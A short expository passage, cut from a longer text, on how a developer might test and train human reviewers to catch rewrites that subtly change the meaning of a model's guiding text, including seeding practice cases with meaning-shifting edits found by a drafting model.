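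The developer could also randomly assign reviewers to receive either the full display or only clean copies of the old and new texts. Comparing the groups would show how much the display helps, and the developer could drop any part that made no difference.

The method is limited because the people who write the seeds include only the kinds of change they have thought of. A drafting model could supply less predictable ones. The developer would ask it to improve the flow of a hundred passages, use a behavioural comparison to find the rewrites that changed the model's answers, and plant those. Reviewers would then practise on the kind of mistake that turned "unless" into "even if".
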